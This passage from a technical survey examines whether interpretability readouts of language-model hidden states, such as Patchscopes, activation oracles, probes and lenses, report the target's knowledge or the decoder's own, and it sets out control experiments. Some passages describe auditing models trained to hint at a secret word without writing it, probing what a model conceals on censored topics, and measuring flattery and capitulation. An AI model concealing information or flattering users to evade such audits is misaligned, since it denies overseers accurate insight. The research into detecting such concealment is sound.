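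The reconstruction experiment recovered the input text almost word for word from the states at all tokens, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap. The best score from one state was 13. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", with the right structure but the wrong stadium. Even so, text rebuilt from one state gave more correct currencies than Patchscopes did.

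Li and colleagues also compared the methods when each reads only layer 15 and the decoders insert what they read at the first layer. They write that the rebuilt text always does better in this comparison. In their scores, it beats Patchscopes on nearly all results, but the trained decoder still does better on athletes' positions and sports.

The experiment shows that a decoder could answer by recovering the input, but it doesn't show that decoders actually do so. There is also a small risk that the reconstruction model adds facts of its own, since it is itself a language model. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained it only to reproduce the text exactly.

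*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this control into a readout. The system reconstructs the source text from a hidden state, then passes that text to a separate question-answering model whose weights stay fixed. The second model can still supply "yen" from memory, but a researcher can check whether the reconstructed text already contains "yen".

### People who exist only in training data

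Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, to test the decoders on facts they could not have already learned. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers used two language models to generate 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person. They then fine-tuned the target model, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on these texts, but did not train the decoders on them.

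The dataset has three versions, which differ in how easily someone could guess a person's attributes from the name:

- In the correlated version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names and attributes are the same but the pairings are not. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the attributes are invented too. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

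The source prompt was "My name is" followed by the name, so it contained no attribute. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

| Version | Name as text, no hidden state | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the correlated version, the trained decoder named the right country for 72% of the people. This is not good evidence that it had read the target's new knowledge, because the names themselves gave clues to the country. A model that had no information about these people got 36% of the countries right from their names, and it might have got more with briefer answers. When the names no longer gave clues to the country, the trained decoder's accuracy on countries fell to 3%.

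Patchscopes did better than the trained decoder on the shuffled version, mainly because of its results on sports and board games. Repeated guessing without any hidden state had scored nearly as high, so the any-layer rule accounts for most of this success.

Li and colleagues then scored the same decoders on the shuffled target against the original, correlated answers. The target had been trained on hundreds of texts in which Mohammad Aziz was French. Yet the trained decoder's answers about countries matched the original list for 94% of people and the shuffled one for 3%. Patchscopes also matched the original answers more often than the shuffled ones, scoring 0.47 on board games and 0.41 on sports.

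They take this as evidence that the decoders answer from their own knowledge. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment cannot quite prove it. The target started out as an ordinary Llama, so it had also learned in its original training that Aziz is a common name in Pakistan, and fine-tuning may not have erased this from the hidden state. The decoder could therefore have correctly read "Pakistani name" from the state, even though this was not what the researchers had taught the target.

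The fantasy version rules out this possibility, because no model could associate Gravos Brixuna with Veloria before the fine-tuning. When asked directly, the target got 50% to 92% of the answer tokens right, depending on the attribute, while a Llama without the fine-tuning got none. Every readout scored zero on every attribute.

The zeros could have more than one cause. The target may not look up a person's favourite sport when it reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna", because nothing in that sentence calls for it. The state would then identify the person without containing the sport, and even a perfect readout would not find it. The decoder might also have failed to name a sport that was in the state, because it had no reason to produce a word like "Zephyrball". The zeros do show that success on real countries does not carry over to facts that the decoder has never learned.

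### Teaching the decoder instead

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues reversed the roles of the two models. They fine-tuned a decoder on the fantasy biographies and used it to read hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. The target had no information about these people, so a readout that reported only the target's information should score zero.

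Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, and the trained decoder between 0.12 and 0.45.

This experiment used an extended dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The first column of the table shows how accurately the taught target answers when asked directly, and the second shows the accuracy of a logistic probe on that target's states. The two Patchscopes columns use the same decoder, which had read biographies of some of the people, and differ only in the target.

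| Attribute | Taught target, asked directly | Probe on taught target | Patchscopes on taught target | Patchscopes on untaught target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Patchscopes averaged 0.35 when the target had learned the facts and 0.37 when it had not, so its correct answers evidently did not come from the target's knowledge.

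It is less clear how the decoder arrived at its answers. Li and colleagues suggest that it recognised the people and recalled what it had learned about them. But it had also learned the short list of possible answers, and Patchscopes again had 32 attempts. If those attempts were independent random picks from ten sports, at least one would be right 97% of the time, so even a few different guesses per person could produce scores like these. Patchscopes scored 0.24 for countries, although the decoder got only 14% right when asked directly about people from its training data. It scored only 0.35 for sports, although the decoder got 97% right when asked directly. Neither score fits well with the decoder simply recognising each person and recalling the answer.

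The trained decoder got 45% of the foods right with only one attempt per question, which is harder to explain by guessing, unless a few foods were very common. Whether it recalled the foods or guessed them from a list, the decoder supplied the answers itself, so an auditor would be wrong to treat them as a report on the target.

In a further experiment with the shuffled people, Li and colleagues varied what each model had learned and had the decoder describe a person after each of the target's first ten layers. The descriptions contained the right attribute 1 to 3% of the time when neither model had learned the shuffled biographies, 2 to 3% when only the target had, and 19 to 35% when both had. So the target's knowledge made no measurable difference unless the decoder had also learned the biographies.

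### What the probe's scores support

Failing to return the attributes counts against a readout only if the taught target's states contain them. To check this, Li and colleagues trained logistic probes on the layer-15 states at the end of each name. They trained each probe on 160 people and had it predict the attributes of the other 40, though the target had read about all 200. The probes did about as well as the trained decoder, and they judge it "more likely that the knowledge comes from the activations rather than the probe itself".

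For the 40 test people, the probe had only the hidden state and the frequencies of its training labels to draw on, and no knowledge of its own.

The scores give only modest support. With ten equally common answers, a guesser would get about 4 of the 40 people right, and would get 8 or more right about 4% of the time. The probes got 7 right for countries and 8 each for music genres and board games, which is close to what luck could produce. The 15 correct foods and 12 correct drinks are well above that. But if the answers were unevenly distributed, a probe could do well by always choosing the most common one. For example, if 12 of the 40 people liked the same drink, always choosing that drink would score 0.30.

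The probe could score above chance even if the target learned nothing from the biographies, because invented names may hint at attributes just as real surnames do. Training the same probe on states from a Llama that was not taught the biographies would show how much of the score is due to names and label frequencies. Only the part of the score above that baseline could come from the biographies.

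In the first two columns of the table, the taught target could name 97% of the sports, but the probe found 25%. Perhaps the model mostly looks up the sport after it is asked. Or the sport may be in the state in a form that a linear probe can't learn from 160 examples, especially since Li and colleagues stopped fitting the probe after five iterations. Either way, the probe is too weak to show how much a better readout could have recovered.

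### When target and decoder are the same model

The decoder is ordinarily the target model itself, as when Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J to read GPT-J. The reversal can't happen in that case, because both copies encode the same facts. If the readout returns "yen", GPT-J has learned Japan's currency.

This is a reasonable defence of Patchscopes, but it supports only a claim about the model as a whole, which a researcher could also check by asking the model the question directly. The answer may still come from the weights of the layers after the insertion rather than from the inspected state, and using the same weights for both models makes this harder to notice.

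One of Li and colleagues' own experiments is more favourable to inspection prompts. They described a person from the shuffled dataset by attributes alone and ended the prompt with "Their name is". The target had learned the shuffled pairings, but the decoder had learned the correlated ones and so could not match the description to the right person. When they inserted states from the target's last two layers, the decoder returned part of the right name for 14% of people. The figure was 0% when the target had also learned only the correlated pairings.

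Those names must have come from the target. The researchers note that the target was already about to write the first name by this point, and that the decoder never returned a full name. They add that vocabulary projection would have been a better choice. Still, the result suggests that an inspection prompt can return the target's own knowledge once the target has retrieved it. At "Japan", the target may not yet have retrieved the currency, since nobody has asked about it.

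A decoder from a different model family would make it easier to tell the two models' knowledge apart, but it reads the states badly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's states, Ministral's accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 0.79 for a Llama decoder. They acknowledge that better training might help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found that decoding another model's states works better for the gist of a text than for specific facts about entities.

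The evidence also comes mainly from two models with about 8 billion parameters each, and larger models might store or decode facts differently. Nearly all the tests ask for short factual answers, where a decoder's general knowledge helps most, so the results are weaker evidence about readouts of other things, such as a model's uncertainty or plans.

### Decoders trained to read hidden states

A trained decoder also returned invented facts that the target had never learned, so the problem is not specific to training-free methods. Training on hidden states teaches a decoder how to use them but doesn't remove what the decoder already knows. Barez and colleagues describe such failures as severe and prevalent in existing decoders.

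More recent decoders do better on some tests of privileged information. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and the prediction of nearby text. They applied the decoders to fine-tuned copies of the target model, whose states were not in the training data. On their own version of the shuffled-people test, accuracy in three open models rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to 14% with a trained one. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

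The targets answered over 80% of the same questions, so the oracles missed most of the facts the targets could supply. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the targets did barely better than chance when the questions required a yes or no answer. They suspect that fine-tuning had left the facts poorly represented in the hidden states, which would limit any readout.

A better demonstration uses models that have learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects the model's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6% on such a task. Among answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but these covered only a fifth of the cases. An oracle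 relying on its own knowledge could not achieve these results. However, these models learned to build whole conversations around this one word, so it is probably far easier to find than one person's favourite drink.

On other tasks, the oracles' answers depended very little on the target's state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) used 54 short passages that a model had written while solving a puzzle. Each passage could follow either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a necessary number, so the hidden states differed even though the words were the same. The oracle classified both cases the same way for 53 of the 54 passages and never identified what was missing.

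They also asked an oracle built from Qwen3 what Qwen3 was concealing about topics censored in China. The oracle could answer, but it had the same knowledge as the target, and it sometimes revealed more when no hidden states were inserted. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened its censorship, so its answers showed what Qwen3 had learned but not what Qwen3 was representing as it wrote its evasive reply.

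Bauer and colleagues argue that some negative results understate what oracles can do. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides differences in how strongly they favour "No". On a test for flattery, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative preference for "Yes" ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. When asked why a model was about to change its approach, an oracle given the last 50 states also scored higher than Qwen3-8B reading the full text. However, the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and extra training on narrow tasks never made them outperform simple linear probes.

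Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of decoder, are trained without questions and answers. One model describes a hidden state in words, a second tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards a close match. This ties the description to the state but doesn't ensure that every statement in it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which such descriptions were enough to identify the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear probes were better at classifying the same states. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the usual training the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. A description of the state at "Japan" could mention the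 yen because this helps the second model identify Japan, even if the state holds no information about the currency.

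## What each readout could have known in advance, and how to check

A decoder with a language model's knowledge can easily answer from that knowledge instead of from the hidden state, but nearly every readout adds something of its own to what it reads. These additions differ so much between methods that no single test covers them all.

### Seven readouts compared

The table assumes hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For the trained probe and the difference of means, it also assumes a list of twenty currencies.

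| Readout | Numbers estimated | Attribute labels seen | Researcher's choices | Knowledge from pretraining | Computation after the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 81,940 | One per training country | Layer, token, answer list, length of training | None | One matrix multiplication |
| Difference of means | 81,920 | One per country averaged | Layer, token, text, covariance correction | None | One matrix multiplication |
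| Vocabulary projection | 0 | None | Layer, token, how many top words count | Similarities between words in the unembedding matrix | Normalisation and one multiplication |
| Attribute lens | 16,781,312 per relation | Eight, inside the prompts | Layer, scaling constant, examples | Averaged slopes of the later layers, unembedding matrix | Two multiplications and normalisation |
| Tuned lens | 16,781,312 per layer | None | Layer, training text, how many top words count | The model's final predictions, unembedding matrix | Two multiplications and normalisation |
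| Jacobian lens | 16,777,216 per layer | None | Layer, text, how many top words count | Averaged slopes of the later layers, unembedding matrix | Two multiplications and normalisation |
| Inspection prompt | 0 | None | Wording, source layer, insertion layer, length of answer | Everything in the decoder's layers after the insertion | Up to the whole decoder, once per token written |

The labels column counts only the labels used to build the readout. A researcher who chooses the layer or scaling constant by its score also uses labels, so a method marked "None" can still depend on the answers.

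Learning from labels and computing an answer are separate abilities. A linear probe learns easily from labels, but once trained, it only multiplies the state by one matrix, so it can't work out an answer that takes several steps. An inspection prompt learns nothing from labels, but it lets the model apply billions of trained weights to the inserted state.

In trained probes, the ability to memorise pairs and the ability to compute complicated functions tend to grow together, because extra hidden units give an MLP more of both. The debate about how simple a probe should be therefore covered both abilities at once, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed. An inspection prompt can have the second ability without the first. It would pass Hewitt and Liang's random-label test perfectly, because it never receives the labels, but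 that test can't detect a decoder that looks up the yen by itself.

### Information that a given readout can use

Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that, by the usual mathematical measure, every layer carries as much information about Japan's currency as the printed word "Japan". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much a reader with limited computing power can extract. One of its examples is an encrypted message, which fully determines the original text for a reader with unlimited computing power but is useless to everyone else.

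Let V be a family of readouts, such as all linear probes. When the family has access to the state X, the uncertainty that remains about the attribute Y is

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

where f[X](Y) is the probability that readout f gives to the correct attribute. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without the state, when a readout can only guess from how common each attribute is. The usable information is the difference between them:

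I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a country uses the euro exactly when the two are equal. No linear probe can get a lower average log loss than a 50/50 guess, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A small neural network can compare the two coordinates, so it gets the full 1 bit.

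If V, the family of functions a readout may use, contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. A linear probe may therefore recover more about the currency from the hidden state at layer 15 than from the one at layer 1, although both states identify Japan.

Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in estimating this quantity from examples. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so it helps little with thirty countries. For twenty currencies, one term alone comes to about 2.7 nats at 90% confidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the total uncertainty about the currency is at most 3.0 nats.

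A trained probe is the best readout that training could find in its family. A fixed readout, such as the vocabulary projection or one inspection prompt, is the only member of its family besides constant guesses, which Xu and colleagues require in every family so that a reader can ignore the state. The minimum in the formula is therefore the fixed readout's average loss, or the loss of a constant guess if that is lower.

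In the invented vocabulary-projection example, "yen" had a probability of 0.219 among four tokens, a loss of 2.19 bits. An even guess among the four would lose 2 bits, so the readout did worse than guessing. If the researcher allows only the two currencies as answers, the same hidden state and matrix give "yen" a probability of 0.77, a loss of 0.38 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess.

A fixed readout's score measures how often that readout returns the right currency from the state, which doesn't establish whether the state stores the currency. The score can be low even if the state contains the currency. A powerful readout can also score high when the state only identifies the country and the readout supplies the currency.

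In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) show how much the result depends on the readout method. They gave eight language models 500 factual questions each and examined the cases where the model scored a wrong first token above the right one. They called the right answer readable if, in the middle layers, it outscored every one of up to eight wrong answers to the same kind of question. With eight wrong answers, about 11% of right answers would pass by chance.

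| Reader | Failures with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 23–42 |
| Map fitted to the model's final state | 33–43 |
| Trained probe | 27–31 |
| Same probe trained on random answers | 10–15 |

The three readers marked similar numbers of failures as readable, but often on different questions. Only 36 to 59% of the failures that either the projection or the fitted map marked as readable were marked by both. All three readers agreed on 10 to 16% of failures. Which answers count as "in" the model therefore depends on the reader.

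Ruscio and Thompson give some caveats about the two fitted readers. They fitted and tested the readers on different records, but the same person or question could appear in both sets. In some of the models, the probe compares the hidden state with the word vectors that make up the unembedding matrix, so it isn't independent of the projection. The random-answer control tests whether the training procedure and candidate lists alone produce readable answers, not how well the probe memorises facts.

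### Matching the check to the risk

Shuffling the labels tests whether a readout that learns from labels has memorised them, but it can't detect cues in the input. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, as they should. A separate control used only word statistics from the text, and the probes trained on the real labels beat it in some models and layers but not all.

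Random labels are also awkward to assign to names of several words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that the original control task assigns a label to each word, with no obvious extension to longer names. For currencies, though, a researcher can assign one random currency to the whole name "United States".

Running a readout on an untrained copy of the network tests whether it can get the answer from cues in the input. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), classifiers on untrained networks identified parts of speech with about 94% accuracy, compared with 94.5 to 96.1% for classifiers on trained language models at the same layer. The equivalent check for an inspection prompt is to take the vector for "Japan" from before the first layer and insert it into the trained decoder.

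*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a trained network as the control. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail a response with 0.866 accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had only processed the prompts. Much of the first probe's accuracy was therefore achievable from the prompts alone, and some of the remaining gap may arise because the larger model represents them in more detail.

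Subtracting a baseline score can also hide something. If a state stored the currency only for countries whose names give no clue to it, a probe on that state could do worse than one on the bare name, and the difference would be negative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here Perf is the probe's performance, and [B; h] is the baseline vector followed by the hidden state. In the second term, zeros replace the state. The difference therefore measures what the state adds to the name, and is not reduced by what the state leaves out. On ELMo, this method reduced the first layer's apparent advantage over the second for parts of speech from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. For named entities, the pattern across layers did not change.

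When a readout's layer or prompt is chosen by search, the baseline should repeat the same search. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer this way can inflate scores in models of brain recordings. Choosing the best layer on the test data rather than on separate validation data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the output only because of this choice.

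To check a probe, the researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at every layer and keeps the highest score, as *Excess Separability* (2026) does. Repeating this many times shows how high the best layer scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the general rule that such a baseline must repeat the entire analysis, including the selection.

An inspection prompt needs no refitting. If hit(i, ℓ, a) is 1 when the text for country i at insertion layer ℓ contains currency a, and 0 otherwise, the any-layer score is

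T = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ℓ of hit(i, ℓ, aᵢ)

For the baseline, the researcher keeps the generated texts and swaps the correct answers between countries, so Japan's 28 texts might be checked for "peso". The baseline rises if the decoder mentions several currencies in each text, or if it answers "dollar" for every country and many of them use a dollar.

Choosing on one set and scoring on another avoids the problem more directly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 1,089 locations in a model for demographic identity. As one correction, it chose the location using three prompt templates and scored it on the fourth.

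A researcher can test whether a decoder supplies the answer by giving it only the text. On currencies, Llama scored 0.82 this way. But if a decoder scores the same with the text as with the hidden state, the scores don't show which source it used. Finding out requires questions on which the target model and the decoder would give different answers, as they did for the invented people in PersonaQA.

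Real countries can provide such disagreements. Li and colleagues suggest using facts that changed between two models' training dates. Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in January 2023, so a target trained before the change and a decoder trained after it might give different answers about Croatia's currency. Both should first answer that question directly, since the newer model's training data will also include text about the kuna.

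### Country to currency, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to show that the state at a country's name after layer 15 contains the currency, not just the country's identity. With thirty countries, the researcher could use half to choose the prompt and other settings and half to test them. Ten correct answers out of fifteen would give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy from about 42% to 85%, so the test could detect only large differences.

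The first step is to ask the target model directly for the attribute, such as Japan's currency. If it answers "yen", it has learned the fact, and the readout can only show where the information appears. If it answers wrongly but the readout returns "yen", the model could have hidden knowledge, and the later checks matter more.

| Check | Result against the claim | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
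| Train on shuffled currencies (probe or difference of means) | The readout learns them, so its score on training countries is worthless and only held-out countries count | It can't learn them, so a good training score means something |
| Use an untrained network, or the name's vector from before the first layer | The score stays high, so the name or the readout is enough | The score falls, so what the trained layers computed matters |
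| Swap the correct answers between countries and repeat the search | The score stays high, so lucky or common answers explain it | The score falls, so the readout distinguishes between countries |
| Give the decoder the country's name as text | The text does as well, so the state may only identify the country | The state does better, so it adds something to the name |
| Teach only the target a false currency | The readout still returns "yen" | The readout returns the false currency |

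For the last check, the researcher could fine-tune a copy of the target on texts in which Japan uses the florin, confirm that it now answers "florin", and read its states with an unchanged decoder or lens. If the readout returns "florin" for the copy but not for the original model, the information came from the target. This result, the strongest in the table, would justify saying that the state carries the target's own record of the currency in a form this readout can extract.

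An answer of "yen" would probably come from the readout's own knowledge, though fine-tuning may also have left the old fact in the target. Training only the decoder on the florin, as in the reversed test by Li and colleagues, would show whether the decoder supplies such answers. If the readout returns neither currency, the result is inconclusive, like the zeros on the fantasy version of PersonaQA.

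For the vocabulary projection, the second and third checks matter most.

### Information present and information used

A readout could pass every check and still return information that the model never uses. Researchers test for use by changing the hidden state and observing the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) applies this test to a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects.

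To get each direction, they subtracted the model's average state before it kept its answer from its average state before it gave in, comparing only replies to the same question. They scored each direction by how often it ranked a reply where the model gave in above one where it kept its answer, so 0.5 is chance. In three models, they then removed the direction from every layer and counted how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

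| Model | Direction's score | Switches before removal (%) | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest score had a detectable effect, and about three quarters of the switches still remained. The direction that scored 0.632 had clearly beaten its shuffled-label baseline, so a researcher who checked only for significance would have reported it as a finding.

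Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a readout predicts whether the model uses the direction. Three different models are weak evidence for this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction might matter as much as the one in the larger Qwen model. A fourth direction, which scored 0.720 in Qwen2.5-14B, would have been a useful test, but they postponed the test to save money.

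The two null results may also have occurred because removing one direction usually leaves the information in place, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. For example, a state might store an attribute y twice, as (y, y), while a probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can use the second. If the model uses the second copy, the deletion won't change its behaviour, even though the model uses the attribute. The deletion will change the behaviour of a model that uses the first copy, but y will still be in the state.

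In Jiang's experiments on small models that tracked brackets and other simple sequences, a new probe trained after the estimated directions were removed recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same result for probes that identify the language a model is writing in. In three current models, removing the directions cut the original probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36%, while a retrained probe stayed above 99.7%.

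Jiang instead keeps fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions.

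In one training run, the model kept solving the task after linear probes could no longer read the information. It may have used a nonlinear form of that information. Thirty countries are too few to apply this procedure to currencies, because a new probe could almost always fit them.

Removing a readable direction can even have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), repeated names seemed to mislead a small model, and a direction marked the cases where a name was repeated. Removing more and more of that direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.230.

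Even when a direction affects behaviour, the components most similar to it may not be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a truth direction and changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into thousands of separate features. Removing the 16 features closest to the direction changed only 6.8% of answers, while removing 16 features that were both close to it and able to affect the output changed 12.1%.

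Ruscio and Thompson found a similar gap between reading an answer and writing it. They edited the model's final state to give the right answer the support it typically has when the model succeeds, which made the right first token rank highest in 83 to 92% of failures. Among failures where the right token trailed by about the same margin, the edit corrected those where the answer was readable less often in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five. We would expect the opposite if a readable answer were almost written already.

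To test whether the model uses the part of its internal state for Japan that appears to represent the yen, one could change that part, then ask for both Japan's currency and its capital. If only the currency answer changes, the model uses that part for the currency. Hernandez and colleagues changed GPT-J's currency answers 98% of the time with their edits, but they didn't also ask about the capital.

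### When a trained probe is the better choice

A linear probe is easier to interpret than an inspection prompt for finding out what a hidden state contains, provided enough entities share each label. When the probe gives the right continent for a held-out country, the answer must come from the state, with some help from label frequencies or clues in the name, and the checks above can measure both kinds of help. With an inspection prompt, the answer can also come from the decoder's own knowledge.

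A probe also works for attributes that no single word expresses. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to recognise which relation a sentence expresses, such as one person being another's child. With five relations and only five examples of each, the probes reached up to 91% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. They did best on the contributions of individual attention heads, which gave 91% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 87% for the combined attention state.

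Because a linear probe adds up its inputs, Popovič and Färber could trace each decision back to particular attention heads and words. Few of the errors seemed to come from shortcuts based on similar wording. They stress that such a trace explains the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. Even so, a researcher can use the trace to find out why a probe was wrong, which is much harder with a decoder that writes free text.

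With only thirty countries, a researcher could train a probe on whether a country uses the euro, since several of them do. For the yen, the researcher could use the vocabulary projection or an attribute lens.
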